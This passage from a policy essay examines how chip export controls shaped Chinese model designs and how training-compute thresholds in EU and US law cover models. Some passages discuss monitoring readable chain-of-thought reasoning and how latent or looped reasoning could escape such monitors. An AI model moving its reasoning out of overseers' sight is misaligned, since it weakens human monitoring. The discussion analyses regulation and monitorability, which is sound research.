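Zhao and colleagues connect these choices to the export rules. They write that the H800's internal links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900 "for regulatory compliance", and that they designed the model with such limits in mind. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several chips and needs very fast links. Their network had room for 16,384 chips, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000.

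Nvidia reduced the H800's link speed and some high-precision arithmetic that matters little for AI, but left its memory unchanged. Compressed attention and 8-bit training therefore help a company that has few chips or wants to save money, rather than compensating for a weaker chip. The four-machine limit would make sense even with H100s, because the links within a machine would then be even faster relative to the network between machines. Avoiding tensor parallelism was the clearest response to the slower links, and it changes how engineers divide the work without changing the model's architecture.

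### Newer models and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has continued in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that also merges the stored numbers of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the arithmetic per new token and 10% of the attention memory that the previous version needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model in which several layers share one store of 4-bit numbers. Apart from a small store for recent text, this model needs 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than V3 and 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. The engineers explain that AI agents read a great deal of text and that memory had become a main obstacle to running them cheaply.

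Other Chinese laboratories have saved memory too. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses DeepSeek's form of attention and has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Alibaba instead replaced most of the attention layers in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 was one of the strongest open models by September 2026, and V4.1-Flash performs about as well on reasoning tests.

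The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to use Huawei's Ascend chips. So far it has been easier to run models on them than to train new ones. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's models on a large Huawei system. DeepSeek tested V4's method of overlapping communication between chips with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and found that the model ran at least 1.5 times as fast. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, hit technical problems and gone back to Nvidia.

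Huawei has shown that such training is possible. In May 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They used simulations to find a design that suited the hardware, and arrived at a mixture of experts much like DeepSeek's. A complete change of chip supplier therefore did not lead to a new paradigm. The controls may also not be the only reason for Huawei's progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites some analysts who point out that China was working towards independence in chips long before 2022.

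### Did the controls cause these designs?

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient, and compares this to natural selection. It cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to run as American ones. The engineers' remarks support part of this argument, as does a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The timing also fits, because DeepSeek introduced compressed attention in May 2024, seven months after the US banned exports of the H800 to China.

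But the low training cost of DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence than it looks. The $5.6 million figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek notes in its report that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it can't be compared with a rival's whole development budget.

Efficiency is also valuable to companies that can buy any chip. Zhao and colleagues write that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) notes that American university laboratories, which are short of chips for other reasons, also make up for weak hardware with better software.

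Western developers are the comparison group. Google described a large mixture-of-experts model, GShard, in 2020, and the French company Mistral released a popular one in December 2023. Meta's Llama 4, from 2025, uses experts in most of its layers, as DeepSeek-V3 does (*LIMINAL* (2025)). OpenAI's open-weight models from the same year are also mixtures of experts. None of these companies faced a chip ban, so the controls can't be the main reason this design spread.

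Comparing Chinese models supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek's first large model, from late 2023, was conventional, using all its parameters for every token, although the controls were already a year old. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, was also conventional. Alibaba faced the same rules as DeepSeek but had far more chips, which suggests that the number of chips mattered more to the choice of architecture than the rules about each chip.

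The change from the H800 to the H20 is another test of whether the export rules determined the design of Chinese models. If laboratories mainly adapted to the chips on sale, they should have focused on reducing arithmetic after 2023, because the H20 had plenty of memory. Yet V4 reduced memory use more than arithmetic. This counts only somewhat against the idea that the rules determined the design, because memory was scarce for Huawei's chips.

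The evidence suggests that DeepSeek would have built an efficient mixture of experts even without the controls, because it was a small company competing with much richer ones. Compressed attention is the most plausible exception, since no Western laboratory had published anything as effective. Even there, the controls probably affected the timing of the research more than its direction.

### Copying as another explanation

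In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, offered a different explanation for cheap Chinese models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of training on billions of tokens taken from American models. According to the agencies, the companies used resellers to get around regional blocks, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and extracted the models' chains of thought. The agencies call this distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it saved them time and money. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the real cost of this data.

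The agencies say that DeepSeek copied American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the first versions of V3 and R1. The agencies may mean later versions, but then the copying they describe can't explain the original results. In a 2025 article in Nature, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not added such answers deliberately.

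Even if every allegation is true, distillation explains the models' abilities better than it explains their architectures. A company that trains on Claude's answers learns nothing about how Claude's layers work, and it can use those answers to train almost any design. Distillation may have weakened the controls' effect on architecture, because a laboratory that can copy abilities cheaply has less need to invent an efficient design.

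It could also make AI reasoning less visible to outsiders. American companies now have a stronger reason to hide their models' chains of thought from customers, since a competitor can train on them. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. If companies mistake independent safety researchers for copiers, those researchers will get misleading results.

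### Are the new designs easier to align?

Chinese laboratories' more efficient designs are mostly no different for safety. DeepSeek's models are still transformers that write out their reasoning, so a monitor can read it. Lower-precision numbers and better scheduling have no obvious effect on a model's goals. Measurements by Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixtures of experts may slightly limit hidden reasoning, but merging the stored numbers of neighbouring tokens makes it harder to tell which token a layer is using.

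The most useful effect of the export controls may be to reduce the compute needed for written reasoning. DeepSeek's engineers present V4's efficiency as a way to let models reason at greater length, and longer written reasoning is usually easier to monitor. If models can process long texts with little compute, developers have less reason to move reasoning into a model's internal numbers, known as latent reasoning. Nobody planned this benefit, and it would disappear if latent reasoning turned out to be much more capable.

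The designs have spread abroad unevenly. Mistral's largest open model of December 2025 closely follows DeepSeek-V3's architecture, including its compressed attention. Llama 4 and OpenAI's open models use mixture-of-experts layers but keep the older method of sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads. Closed models may use DeepSeek's methods too, but their developers don't disclose such details. Chinese models now lead in downloads, so many more people use these designs without having chosen them.

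A government that wanted to use chip rules for safety would have to consider which model designs they favour. Looping saves communication between chips but not arithmetic, so a rule like the one of October 2022, which made fast links between chips scarce, gives developers a small extra reason to try it. A limit on arithmetic would discourage looping, because every additional loop uses more arithmetic. Officials who restrict the wrong resource could therefore encourage reasoning that nobody can read. Researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance helped to develop the looped model Ouro in 2025, though there is no sign that chip rules were their reason.

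## Training-compute thresholds in law, checked against the models they cover

Several governments decide which AI models need extra oversight by how much computation went into training them. No law in force requires developers to use a particular architecture, but these thresholds favour mixtures of experts, distilled models and models that do much of their computing after release. They disadvantage interpretable designs that need more computation to reach the same ability. So far this has probably not changed what anyone built, because complying costs far less than redesigning a model.

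### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining, according to a recital in the Act.

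The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose AI if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP, and its developer then has lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

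President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, a total that includes fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk. Every developer of such a model must publish a brief report on it, according to the California Assembly, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million.

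California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, went further than California's law by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
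|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose AI | 10²³ | None | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | None | Revoked |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million for the main duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Modelled on California's law | Modelled on California's law | Starts in January 2027 |

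### Where real models fall

The rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens counts about two operations per parameter for processing each token and about four for working out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, it gives:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold but about a third of California's.

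The same formula gives rough figures for models whose developers have published the details.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
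| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B or better on many tests, yet its estimated training compute is less than a tenth as large. If it had used all its parameters for every token, its training compute would have been 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the EU's presumption would have applied.

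### Designs that the measure favours

Mixtures of experts gain the most obvious advantage, and it may grow with the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the real pattern is anything like this, the design saves the most compute in runs near the legal thresholds.

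Better algorithms also allow more capable models to fall below a fixed threshold. If a new training method cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now takes 10²⁵.

A distilled model can also stay under a compute threshold that its teacher crossed. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 3 trillion tokens of training text for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, and training the student takes another 5.4 × 10²³. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is only 2.9 × 10²⁴. The student owes its quality to the teacher's own training, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but including that in the student's total would require an explicit rule. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's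 *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), smaller variants of a model still count as general-purpose AI if the larger one did.

The thresholds don't count computation used after a model's release. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses 100 times as much computation per answer as one that writes 500, but the two may have used the same amount in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The thresholds do capture part of what makes these models better, because reinforcement learning counts as training.

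Compute thresholds bear on the dispute over looped models because they give developers a small reason not to train with loops but no reason to avoid adding them later. Suppose a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter model above with half its layers running three times. Each token then takes as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 50 + (3 × 50) = 200 billion parameters, so training uses about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the EU's threshold. If the developer instead trains an ordinary model and adds loops afterwards, as Titus did with an open-weight model, the training total barely changes. Increasing the number of loops in a finished model adds nothing to it.

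### Designs that the measure burdens

Weight-sparse transformers fare worst under these thresholds. If they still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary transformers at larger sizes, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That model would be presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU and might cross California's threshold too, despite being only as capable as a 2020 model and much easier to inspect. DeepSeek-V3, which is far more capable and much harder to interpret, would fall below both thresholds.

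LawZero's Scientist AI could run into a smaller version of this problem, because its training material has to be rewritten before the Predictor learns from it. Rewriting 15 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter language model would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the EU would probably count as synthetic data generation. Training a Predictor of the same size would take another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

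In practice neither law would hurt such projects much. A developer can contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model's actual capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. In California, a non-profit with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter reporting duties. The revenue test probably protects small developers of unusual designs better than any adjustment to the compute formula would.

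### Most Claude models were below California's line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). He also said that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

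Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to show which models are covered. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models used 650 billion parameters per token and were trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times California's threshold. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold. Nesov still thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

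If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, since training one such model is enough. But according to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and a Claude model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't qualify, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway. The larger gap is that the law would not apply at all to a company that learns to train as efficiently as Anthropic and never exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

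The EU's threshold covers far more models. When the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the choice of 10²⁵, only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold, from 12 developers. It estimated that very few of them, including xAI's Grok 3, exceeded 10²⁶. Kaplan's disclosure suggests caution about such counts, especially near 10²⁶, where an estimate that is off by a factor of three or four can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

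Where to set the threshold is now a political dispute in Washington. In October 2026 a draft bill written by Anthropic proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden start-ups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

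Kaplan's disclosure weakens the comparison, since even a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss most of the year's Claude models. But Sacks has a point about cost. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million. A low threshold with a revenue test would cover efficient models from large companies and exempt most start-ups, which seems better than either threshold alone.

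### Did anyone design a model to stay below a line?

No developer appears to have said that it kept a model's training compute below a legal threshold to avoid regulation, and there are better explanations for the models that fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek had too few chips and wanted to save money. Anthropic benefits from cheaper training regardless of the law, and it proposed a threshold ten times lower than California's, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

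These laws have also given developers little incentive to change their designs. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and complying mostly means writing and publishing documents. A laboratory that spends $140 million on a training run has no reason to give up performance to avoid those requirements. The EU's duties are heavier and its fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after developers had chosen the designs of most current models.

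Economists commonly detect this kind of avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the level at which a tax rises sharply. A cluster of models at 9 × 10²⁴ or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would similarly suggest that developers were limiting training compute to stay below a threshold. Public estimates are too imprecise for this test, because Nesov's revision alone is large enough to hide such a cluster. Regulators could run it if developers had to report their training compute confidentially, including for models just below the threshold.

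Laboratories would be more likely to stay below a threshold if crossing it meant waiting for a licence. A laboratory might then train a smaller model and rely on more computation after release, through written reasoning or loops. The law would have pushed it towards a different design even though nobody had decided that the design was safer.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds want a simple way to decide which developers should look more closely at their models, and don't claim that training compute measures danger accurately. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. Pinsent Masons cites the EU's reasoning that developers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. California has adopted similar criteria for any future definition,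 which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists as early determination, simplicity and whether outsiders can verify the result.

A first filter will make mistakes, so it matters how easily officials can correct them. The EU has three ways to do so. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can either designate a model below the line as a systemic risk or change the threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". California's method is slower, because the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators acknowledged in one of the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day. Reason Foundation's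 *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the thresholds as clear and narrow for now, but says the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

The defence supports using compute thresholds to decide who should publish a safety plan. It gives little support for using them to choose between paradigms, because a count of operations doesn't show whether a model reasons in English or in internal numbers.

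Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, might be a better guide than training compute in one respect, because a laboratory could not get around a loss limit by using a more efficient algorithm. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's research also links better prediction to less readable reasoning. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models many of their most useful skills. A laboratory could therefore respect the limit and put its extra effort into that stage.

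### Bills that could reach architecture

Three frontier AI bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none regulates architecture directly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would organise evaluations and could block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with duties that depend on the developer's size, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more powerful successor, as a type of catastrophic risk. It sets no binding safety standards.
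- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Anthropic's draft bill took a similar approach. It would let the government block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that some of the company's newer ideas about pacing AI were not yet ready to become law.

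In November, California's government recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A cap would restrict the use of AI in designing new models, but developers could still design any kind of model. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions another option, limiting the share of computing power that companies use for research. This could entrench the current paradigm, because a laboratory with less computing power for experiments would probably drop its most unfamiliar designs first.

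Some of these powers could still affect architecture. Under the MONITOR Act, officials might refuse to approve a model if nobody could check its reasoning, and liability under the SAFE AI Act would give companies a financial reason to keep their agents easy to monitor. Either effect would depend on how the regulator and the courts applied these laws.

Officials would also have to know what they were approving. The EU already requires developers of most general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for their main design choices, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office could ask OpenAI how many times Astra runs its layers, but it has no rule against any particular number.
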